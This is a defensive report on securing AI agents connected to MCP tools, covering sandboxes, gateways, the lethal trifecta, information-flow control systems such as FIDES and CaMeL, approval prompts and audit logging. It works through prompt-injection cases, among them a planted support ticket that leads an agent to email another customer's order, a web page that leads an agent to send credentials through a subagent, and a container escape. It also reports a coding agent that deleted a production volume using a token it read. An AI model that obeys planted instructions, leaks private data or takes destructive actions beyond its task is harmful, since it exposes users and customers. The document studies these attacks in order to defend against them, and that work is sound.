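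Docker's other figures suggest two possible sources. One is *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which examined 1,899 open-source servers and found poisoned tool descriptions in 5.5% and "code smells", or signs of poor design, in 66%. Docker cites both numbers, but the paper's abstract gives no figure for URL fetching.

Equixly's *MCP Servers* (2025), a post by a security testing company, is a closer match. It has the same figures as Docker for command injection (43%) and for access to files outside the intended directories (22%), but it reports that 30% of the servers tested allowed unrestricted URL fetching, so Docker's 33% may be a miscopied 30%. Equixly does not say how many servers it tested, so even the 30% is weak evidence.

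None of these studies measured how many servers have unrestricted network access. A server without a URL-fetching tool can still connect to any address once an attacker controls it, unless a firewall or sandbox prevents this. Among local servers, the share with unrestricted access is probably well above a third, because common host applications have run them without a firewall or sandbox.

### Sandboxes

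A sandbox restricts which files, network addresses and other resources a program can use. According to Errico and colleagues, Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar applications ran local MCP servers without one by default in 2025. Installing a server means running a stranger's code with the user's own credentials, though the user may think of it as "connecting my agent to Slack".

Sandboxes matter for remote servers too. Padilla counted 687 tools on internet-facing servers that could run shell commands and had no access controls. If a caller misuses such a tool, the server's sandbox may be all that protects the rest of the machine.

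Errico and colleagues recommend running every MCP server in a container or virtual machine with these restrictions:

- The server can write only to directories that somebody has chosen for it.
- It can connect only to approved addresses.
- It has limits on processing power, memory and disk space.
- It receives no credentials or settings from the machine it runs on.

Model Context Protocol similarly recommends starting local servers with minimal privileges and letting users grant more, such as access to a particular directory.

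*MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) presents SandScope, a tool for examining how a server behaves before adopting it. SandScope can run programs in WebAssembly, a portable format, inside a sandbox. The sandbox gives them one data directory and selected settings, and it blocks or supervises network access by default. SandScope can also run ordinary MCP servers, but with weaker containment, so the paper recommends adding a sandbox such as Docker for untrusted tools.

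Sandboxing an agent can also prevent accidents. If PocketOS had limited its coding agent to the files for its task, the agent could not have read the token it used to delete the storage volume.

A program may be able to escape a badly configured container. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a compromised server escapes through a directory that the container shares with the host machine. In another, the container has access to Docker's control interface, and the server uses it to start a new container that can reach all of the host's files. They advise never giving an MCP server access to that interface.

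A malicious weather server in a perfect sandbox can still return text that leads the agent to misuse a banking server, so Docker's claim that its MCP tools systematically eliminate each class of vulnerability is too strong. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) recommends combining sandboxes, file restrictions and outbound controls with checks on tool inputs, and warns developers not to assume that the data a tool returns is harmless.

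### Gateways between agents and tools

An MCP gateway is a proxy between agents and MCP servers. Tool calls pass through it, so administrators can set rules in one place for which agent may use which tool. Docker's *Securing Model Context Protocol* describes such rules as essential once teams use many MCP tools, and says they must be enforced while the agents run.

Gateways are useful because many servers offer far more tools than a particular agent needs. Errico and colleagues note that GitHub's official MCP server had more than 90 tools, including some that delete files and logs. An agent that only summarises issues might need three of them, and a gateway could hide the rest.

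A gateway can also stop agents from automatically gaining access to tools that a server's developer adds later, such as one for deleting repositories. Errico and colleagues recommend that the gateway block any unapproved tool and tell the user that it needs review. Without that notice, the user would not know why a task had stopped.

A gateway controls only the traffic that goes through it. An employee could install a local server that bypasses it, or an agent could find an API key in a file and call the service directly. Network rules can close some of these routes, for example by having internal MCP servers accept connections only from the gateway.

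Many gateways also store the credentials for the services behind them. This keeps secrets off employees' laptops, but it gives an intruder one place to steal them all, as with the tokens that Drift stored for its customers. Suppose 10 MCP servers each hold one credential and each has an independent 2% chance of compromise in a year. The expected loss is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 credentials a year. If the company moves all 10 credentials to a gateway that also has a 2% chance of compromise, the expected loss is still 0.2. The chance of losing at least one credential falls from 18.3% to 2%, but the chance of losing all 10 at once rises from almost zero to 2%.

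A gateway is therefore worth using if the company can protect it much better than it protected the separate servers, which is plausible when one security team runs it. The company can also spread access across separate gateways for, say, finance and customer support. A gateway can also obtain a short-lived token for each request instead of storing permanent keys.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

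A gateway still allows the shop's agent to read the queue, query the database and send email, because its job requires all three tools. The danger comes from combining them in one session, a run of the agent with a single context.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns users against giving an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally at the same time. Errico and colleagues add that non-developers may not notice when they complete this combination. For example, a product manager might connect a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a support system for everyday work.

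In October 2025, Meta published a broader version called the Agents Rule of Two. It permits an agent to have at most two of three properties in a session:

| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Untrusted content | Untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| Action | Communicating externally | Communicating externally or changing state |

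If a task needs all three, Meta's rule requires either a new session with a fresh context or supervision, such as human approval. Meta describes the rule as a temporary measure until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

The Rule of Two differs from the trifecta mainly in covering changes as well as leaks. An agent that reads strangers' tickets and can edit customer accounts, but has no way to send data out, does not complete the trifecta. Under the Rule of Two, it would still need supervision because it has all three of Meta's properties.

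Two properties can still be enough to cause harm. An agent with no access to anything sensitive could post a malicious link in a public forum after reading a planted instruction. The result of a review may also depend on what the reviewer considers sensitive. For example, a reviewer who saw the build machine used by Cline's issue-sorting agent as a disposable workspace might have approved the agent without checking the cache that the machine shared with the publishing job.

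### Splitting one agent into several

A company can keep the three properties apart by dividing an agent's connections among several agents. If each agent can read and write to all its systems, an even split quickly reduces the number of ordered pairs between which data can move:

| Arrangement | Ordered pairs |
|---|---|
| One agent with 8 systems | 8 × 7 = 56 |
| Two agents with 4 systems each | 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 |
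| Four agents with 2 systems each | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 |

Which systems are grouped together matters as much as the total. Suppose the eight systems include the shop's queue, customer database and email service. There are 70 ways to choose four systems for the first of two agents, and 10 of them leave all three with the same agent. A random split therefore has a 1 in 7 chance of preserving the whole path from the stranger's ticket to the stranger's inbox.

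If each agent had access to only two systems, none would have all three parts of the trifecta. But splitting the agent does not help when a single system contains the entire trifecta, as GitHub did in Invariant Labs' demonstration.

### Shared files, memory and messages

These counts assume that the agents cannot pass anything to each other. If two agents with four systems each can both read and write one shared file, the first can copy data from any of its four systems into the file, and the second can copy it to any of its own four, which adds 16 pairs. Copying in the other direction adds another 16. The total is then 24 + 16 + 16 = 56, the same as for a single agent with access to all eight systems.

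If the first agent can only write to the file and the second can only read it, the total is 24 + 16 = 40. A one-way channel removes only 16 pairs, but it can still be worth having because the company can choose the direction. For example, the company could let a reporting agent receive sales figures from a payments agent but not send anything back.

Shared memory and messages between agents have the same effect as a shared file. So does any business system that both agents can read and write, such as a wiki. An administrator who looks only for direct connections between agents would miss such a system.

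Shen and colleagues describe three agents that process customer records. The first reads them, the second removes people's names and the third stores the result. An attacker who compromises only the first agent adds an instruction to the shared context, and the second agent sends out a copy of the records before removing the names. Shen and colleagues recommend separate contexts for groups of agents with different levels of trust, and labels that record which agent wrote each entry.

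Giving a risky tool to a subordinate agent does not help if the main agent can tell it what to do. Willison, in his posts tagged "lethal-trifecta", quotes a demonstration by the company PromptArmor against Google's Antigravity coding tool. A planted web page led the main agent to collect credentials and source code and have a browser subagent send them to a malicious site.

### When a job needs all three

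Many useful jobs need the combination that these rules forbid. A support agent, for example, has to read messages from strangers, look up private records and reply. Bowley argues in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people do not yet appreciate how much the trifecta restricts what agents can do. In Maloyan and Namiot's experiment, blocking all flows between MCP servers cut task completion by about a third.

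One approach is to split an agent's work into phases, each with only some of the tools. Meta gives the example of an agent that uses the internet first, then permanently loses outside communication before it opens internal systems. Text planted on a web page would remain in the context and might distort the agent's answer, but the agent could no longer send private data out.

The order of the phases matters because an agent that reads private data before it searches the web can put that data in a search query.

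Starting a clean session between phases discards the agent's earlier context. Shen and colleagues suggest periodically wiping the conversation and working out the task again from the user's first request alone. This removes planted instructions the agent has picked up, unless they have also reached its long-term memory or the new session reads the same source again.

The new session usually needs some result from the old one. A free-text summary could carry the planted instruction across, so a safer design passes on only a few fixed fields. The shop could handle a ticket like this:

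1. A session with no tools reads the ticket and fills in a form. The form contains one of five request types, such as "where is my order?", and an order number.
2. Ordinary software checks that the order belongs to the customer who logged in to write the ticket, and rejects the form if it does not.
3. A new session receives the form but not the ticket. It looks up the order and writes a reply.
4. Ordinary software sends the reply to the email address on the customer's account.

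If the customer has three orders, there are only 5 × 3 = 15 valid forms. A planted instruction can influence which of them the first session chooses, but no valid form can name another customer's order or include a different email address. The shop can check in advance that none of the 15 would do serious harm.

The lookup tool must also leave out any text that customers can write, such as delivery notes. Otherwise, a stranger could put the instruction in an order comment, and the new session would read it from the database.

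Some customers' problems will not fit any of the five request types, and an employee will have to handle those. The design suits a support desk where most tickets are alike. It suits a research assistant much less, because the text the assistant finds is the useful result and will not fit in a short form. For research, the first session can give its summary to the user instead of to another agent with access to private systems.

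### Which layers existing defences cover

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, looked at where products and research prototypes for securing MCP offer protection. They assigned 49 attacks to six layers according to where a defender could first stop each one. They then judged which attacks each of 13 defences covers. This table shows the highest share that any one defence covers in each layer:

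| Layer | Highest coverage | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Registries and software supply | 100% | ToolHive |
| MCP servers and tools | 50% | MCP Guardian, ToolHive |
| Network transport | 50% | MCP-Gateway |
| Model | 44% | MCIP-Guardian, MCP-Guard |
| Host application | 38% | MCP-Gateway |
| MCP client | 36% | MCP Guardian, MCP Defender, AIM-MCP |

Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that developers tend to put defences where tools are easiest to inspect, and that hosts, transport and supply chains remain poorly protected. The four defences they classify as isolation are MCP-Gateway, ToolHive, MCP Guardian and MCP-Guard. Such systems limit the damage from a compromised component but do not by themselves detect malicious intent.

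The percentages are rough. Rostamzadeh and colleagues judged coverage from each defence's design and did not test whether it stops attacks. Their figures also conflict. In the summary, ToolHive covers every attack on registries and software supply, but in the attack-by-attack table it covers none of them. According to the text, only MCP-Gateway covers any transport attacks, but two other defences score 25% each in the summary. The transport layer contains four attacks, so one judgement changes a score by 25 percentage points.

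The transport gap may also be smaller than it looks, because the study includes only defences made for MCP. Companies already use encrypted connections, firewalls and egress proxies, which protect MCP traffic as well as other traffic.

The gap in host applications is harder to fill with existing tools. Rostamzadeh and colleagues place attacks that spread from one tool to another in this layer, and their table shows at most one of the 13 defences covering them. A firewall cannot separate two sessions that run in the same application and use the same permitted connections. Only the host controls which text enters each session's context and which tools that session can call.

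## Tracking data between tools, approving actions and logging them

Every tool result and tool call passes through the host, so the host can follow data from one tool to the next. It can then block a call based on what the data is and where it is going, ask a person to decide, or keep a record for investigators. Most access controls are simpler and check only whether a given agent may make a given call.

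### Two permitted calls that leak a record

When the online shop's agent emails one customer's order to another customer, both the lookup and the email are permitted. Li and colleagues note that guardrails that examine each call separately miss this pattern, because the read and the write each look harmless.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that needs an API key to upload software to a company's server. Access control can decide only whether the agent gets the key, but the company wants a narrower rule that lets the agent send the key only to that server.

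Information-flow control enforces rules like this. It attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the labels along as the agent combines data, and checks them before each call. It usually carries the labels through taint tracking, which marks data by its origin and follows the mark through later operations.

### How labels combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes a two-part label for data. The integrity part marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data.

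Data that comes from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels. If any source is untrusted, the result is untrusted. Only people who may read every source may read the result, so if one document is open to A, B and C and another to B, C and D, only B and C may read data that combines them. A model's output normally gets the combined label of its whole context, since any part may have influenced it.

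The host compares these labels with two rules:

- **Trusted action.** A call that changes something, such as a payment, may go ahead only if no untrusted data could have influenced it.
- **Permitted flow.** A call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient is a permitted reader.

For tools that only send data, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows a call that satisfies either rule. A user can therefore tell her agent to send a private file to anyone until the agent reads a stranger's text. After that, the agent can send data only to people already allowed to read that data.

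### One blocked email

Suppose a customer called Ben writes a ticket with planted instructions to send him Carla's order. Ben and the shop's staff may read his ticket, and Carla and the staff may read her order. The label on the agent's context changes as follows:

| Event | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Session starts with the shop's instructions | Trusted | Anyone |
| Agent reads Ben's ticket | Untrusted | Ben, staff |
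| Agent looks up Carla's order | Untrusted | Staff |
| Agent tries to email Ben | Blocked | Ben is not on the list |

The lookup is allowed because it doesn't change anything or send data out. The email fails both rules because the context contains untrusted text and Ben isn't allowed to read everything in it. The ticket's wording doesn't affect either decision, even if the model follows it completely.

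If Ben had asked about his own order, the permitted readers would still have been Ben and the staff, so the agent could have replied to him. It could not have given him a refund without an employee's approval, even if he deserved one, because a refund changes something and his ticket is untrusted.

All this depends on correct labels. The shop must take Ben's identity from his login and the owner of each order from the database. If a developer labels every order as readable by "customers", the email goes out. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* proposes that databases enforce data-flow policies themselves, so that administrators don't have to rely on each agent's developer. Its prototype does this by rewriting queries. Extending the approach to agents with many other tools is still a research problem.

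### Labels that only get stricter

Suppose the agent answers Ben's honest question and then, in the same session, reads a ticket from Carla. Only staff may read both tickets, so the agent can no longer email either customer. Researchers call this label creep. The session's label can become stricter but never looser, so the agent can eventually reach a point where it can do little without approval.

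The shop can avoid much of this by starting a new session for each ticket. A job that has to combine many sources has no such easy fix. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much it helps to divide the work among several agents, using tasks with up to 20 tool calls. They counted the calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

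Labels spread less when agents could pass data directly to the agent that needed it, because every intermediary picks up the labels of the data it relays. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, sending everything through a central agent raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points compared with direct links. Labels also spread less when there were more agents and when only a few of them had the sensitive tools.

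Somebody also has to monitor each direct link. Five fully connected agents have 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 links, and 20 agents have 190. Even the ideal arrangement left many calls under a sensitive label, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a safe way to relax labels. The simulation showed how labels spread, but it did not run a language model, so it can't tell us how many real tasks would fail.

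*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests, as a research direction, relaxing them by estimating how much an output reveals about each source. Most working designs instead try to keep restrictive data out of the model's context.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool without reading the contents. If a user asks for a summary of her latest three emails to go to a colleague on Slack, the agent can work like this:

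1. The agent calls the email tool, and FIDES hides the untrusted text in a variable.
2. The agent asks a separate, quarantined model to summarise the variable. This model has no tools, and FIDES stores its answer in a second variable.
3. The agent sends the second variable to the colleague.

A planted instruction in an email could spoil the summary, but it could not change the recipient or add another call.

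In other tasks, the agent's next step depends on what the text contains, for example when the user wants a calendar entry whenever an email contains a meeting request. The quarantined model can then give the agent a yes-or-no answer. An attacker may be able to flip that answer but can't fit an instruction into one bit. The agent can also read a variable's full contents, and its context then takes on that variable's label.

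Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. These are the completion rates with GPT-4o and no attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

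The second row shows how much label creep reduces the performance of an agent that reads everything directly. FIDES recovers some of the loss, except in travel, where few tasks break the rules and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

Attackers succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without checks. Hiding data in variables cut this to 21. Some attacks still worked because the agent could open a variable and follow instructions it found there. With label checks, no attack succeeded. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues believed the benchmark had scored wrongly.

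The labels in this test were unusually good because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if the benchmark ever plants an attack there. No company has such a list of attack locations. By design, FIDES tracks the data inside a call but not what an observer could infer from the agent's decision to make the call, so that decision can still leak information.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that the planning model receives only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. It uses these to write a Python program that specifies which tools to call. A quarantined model processes any untrusted text while the program runs.

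CaMeL records where each value in the program came from and who may receive it. Before a tool call, it runs a policy for that tool. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these policies are Python functions that inspect the call and return a decision with a reason. They can express more detailed rules than FIDES's labels, but somebody has to write them correctly for every tool.

| | FIDES | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
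| When the model plans | After each tool result | Before it has any tool results |
| Untrusted text | Hidden, but the planning model can open it | Never reaches the planning model |
| Rules | Labels checked against general rules | A policy function for each tool |

CaMeL's program can use data it finds to choose between branches, but only branches the planning model wrote in advance. It therefore cannot handle a request such as "do everything on my to-do list", which doesn't specify the tools needed. FIDES can open the list, but it will then need approval for any call that changes something.

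Planning once also uses fewer tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer screen. The token overhead was 1.88 times for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version, which sent the full history back to the planning model at every step.

### Safe because unfinished

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59.

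An agent that stops early is hard to attack. In tests with the model MiniMax-M2.7, *MetaPermit* (2026) found 5,581 cases in which CaMeL prevented the attack but also failed the user's task. In 4,706 of them (84%), the agent had made at most two tool calls, typically fetching some data without getting to the rest of the task. A model that is better at writing programs might finish more tasks, but it might also give attackers more opportunities.

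In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) measured how much protection comes from planning in advance and how much from labels. Their system also writes a complete plan before it calls any tool. Without label checks, it completed 53.0% of ordinary tasks, and four of 949 attacks succeeded. Adding the checks stopped those four attacks but cut task completion to 29.0%.

The trade may be better than it looks, because the benchmark mostly tests planted instructions, which a fixed plan already resists. An attacker can also plant false data. If an invoice contains the attacker's bank account number, an agent with a sound plan to "pay the invoice" will send the money there. Label checks would stop the payment because the account number is untrusted. They would also stop payment of an honest invoice for the same reason, and this causes much of the lost utility.

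*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Suppose a program starts with a public note that a customer is rich and erases the note if her balance is low. If her balance is high, the erasing step never runs, so CaMeL does not mark the note as depending on the balance, and the program may email it out. To exploit this, an attacker would first have to influence the program, which CaMeL makes difficult. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with machine-checked proofs about how labels spread. Attacks on it succeeded in two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's completion rate.

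### Labels lost between agents

Protection for one agent may not carry over to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three CaMeL agents: one to query a database, one to send messages, and an orchestrator to direct the other two. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database.

The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the planted text as untrusted data. The orchestrator then put its summary into a request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent wrote a new program from the request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

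To fix this, the researchers had agents send instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, with the labels attached. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with the new channels. The improvement over separate CaMeL agents is small on average, but the demonstration shows that an attacker who knows how the agents are connected can target the gap between them.

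### Agents that know the rules

FIDES does not show its model which calls the rules will block, so the model may open a variable unnecessarily and limit its own actions for the rest of the session. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to correct this. PRUDENTIA shows the model the label on its context and the rule for each tool, and requires it to justify opening a variable before it does so.

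They also changed what they measured. Many companies already require approval for any call that changes something, so a fair comparison counts how often each agent has to ask. With the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, the results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
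| Ordinary, asks only when a label check fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

By this measure, label checks save work instead of getting in the way.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to agents that operate a web browser. A web page can mix the site's own text, strangers' reviews and the user's card details, so SPIDES relies on website operators to label each element. The researchers tested it on 28 artificial websites with five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Whenever a model read untrusted text, the researchers let the attacker choose that model's output.

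No attack succeeded even under this harsh assumption, and SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. A rival defence that asks for approval only when data moves between websites let through 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks. The SPIDES results suggest that stronger models have made information-flow control much more practical than the GPT-4o results implied, although the benchmarks differ. The main obstacle is now the labels, which few website operators have a reason to add until many people use agents that read them.

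### A guard on one route

A company can start with something much simpler than full information-flow control, such as a guard that checks whatever the agent tries to write for known secrets. Li and colleagues tested one on the route where agents leaked most in their MCPHunt benchmark, from a web browser to local files, databases and notes. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 39 pairs of identical tasks, with the guard on in one run of each pair.

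The guard blocked 49 writes, and the share of runs with an unsafe write fell from 79.5% to 51.3%. Only the unguarded run was unsafe in 12 pairs, and only the guarded run was unsafe in one. Task success was 76.9% without the guard and 79.5% with it, but with so few pairs, the true effect could be anything from a 15-point loss to a 20-point gain.

The result is encouraging but narrow. It covers one model and one route, and the researchers ran the two sets of tasks one after the other, with slightly different versions of their code. Secrets still got through in half the guarded runs, even though the researchers had planted them and knew exactly what they looked like. A company's guard would also have to detect secrets that nobody has listed.

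### What a person needs to approve

When a label check fails, the host can ask a person instead of blocking the call. The tests of PRUDENTIA and SPIDES assume that this person never makes a mistake. Real users get tired of prompts and start approving them without reading them, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. SPIDES needed 1.84 approvals per completed task, so an employee who gives an agent 50 tasks a day would face about 92 prompts a day.

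A prompt such as "Allow the support agent to send an email?" gives the employee no reason to refuse. In the case of Ben's ticket, a useful prompt would show:

- the recipient's actual address and the full text of the email
- the sources of that text, here Ben's ticket and Carla's order
- the reason for asking, which is that Ben may not read Carla's order
- whether anyone can undo the action.

The host should build the approval prompt from the call itself, because planted text can influence a description written by the model. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing labels and the origin of data because attackers cannot alter them, but leave the design of such prompts to future work. None of these studies tested whether better prompts lead to better decisions.

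Asking the user earlier can reduce the number of approval prompts. When a user wants an agent to work through an emailed list of 10 jobs, each of which changes something, PRUDENTIA lets her either approve the 10 calls separately or read the email once and endorse it as trusted. Endorsement is quicker, but it also covers any line she overlooked, so the host should show her the complete text, including anything her email program would hide. PRUDENTIA has no similar shortcut for releasing private data, because whether that is appropriate depends on who will receive it and why.

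Actions that are hard to reverse need approval whatever their labels, because label checks can miss an agent's own mistakes. PocketOS's agent deleted a production volume by mistake. There was no attacker's text to mark the agent's context as untrusted, so the trusted-action rule might well have allowed the deletion.

### Why ordinary alerts stay silent

If the shop's agent followed Ben's instructions, it would trigger none of the usual break-in alerts, because it would be using its own credentials. The ticket system would record that the agent read a ticket, the database would record that it looked up an order, and the email service would record that it sent a message, each of which it does hundreds of times a day.

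Only the combination is suspicious, and the three records are in separate systems. Even if an analyst compared them, the records might not show that the email contained Carla's order or that Ben's ticket prompted the lookup.

A useful alert therefore describes a path between tools. A broad rule, such as "the agent read an outsider's text and then sent an email", would fire on every ticket. Even a rule that wrongly flagged only 1% of tickets would produce 20 false alarms a day at a shop with 2,000 daily tickets. If the shop had one real attack a month, that would be about 600 false alarms per attack. A more specific rule would work better, such as "the recipient does not own the order that the agent looked up". That rule requires the log to record both the recipient and the order's owner.

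### The fields that reconstruct a crossing

To work out afterwards how data crossed a boundary, investigators need seven fields for every tool call. This is how they might look for the email to Ben, if the shop had no label checks:

| Field | Entry for the email | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Data origin | Ben's ticket; Carla's order | Whose text and data were in the context? |
| User | Support manager who started the session | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
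| Agent | Support agent, session 52 | Which agent and which run made the call? |
| Tool | Send email | Which system did the call reach? |
| Arguments | Ben's address; text of the email | What did the agent ask for? |
| Decision | Allowed by the standard email rule; no human approval | Which control let it through? |
| Effect | Email service accepted the message | Did anything actually happen? |

When each log entry has a time and a session number, an investigator can trace the session from the email back to the lookup and then to the ticket. The shop can then delete the planted text, look for other sessions that read it, and tell Carla what Ben received.

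Data origin is the hardest log field to fill in. A host that tracks labels already has the information. Other hosts can record everything that was in the context at the time of the call, which gives investigators more possible sources to check but should still include the right one. If the agent passes work to another agent, the request must include the data's origin and the user's identity. Otherwise the second agent's log will begin with an apparently trustworthy instruction from the first agent.

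The logged effect of a call should come from the system that carried it out, not from the agent's own account. The host or a gateway should write the log to a place the agent cannot change, since an agent with access to a command shell might delete it by mistake or because it followed planted instructions.

A log that records complete arguments is a target for attackers, because the arguments can include passwords and customer records. The shop could replace each secret with a keyed fingerprint, a short code that is impractical to reverse without the key. The same password always produces the same fingerprint, so investigators could still see that a value the agent read from a file later appeared in an email.
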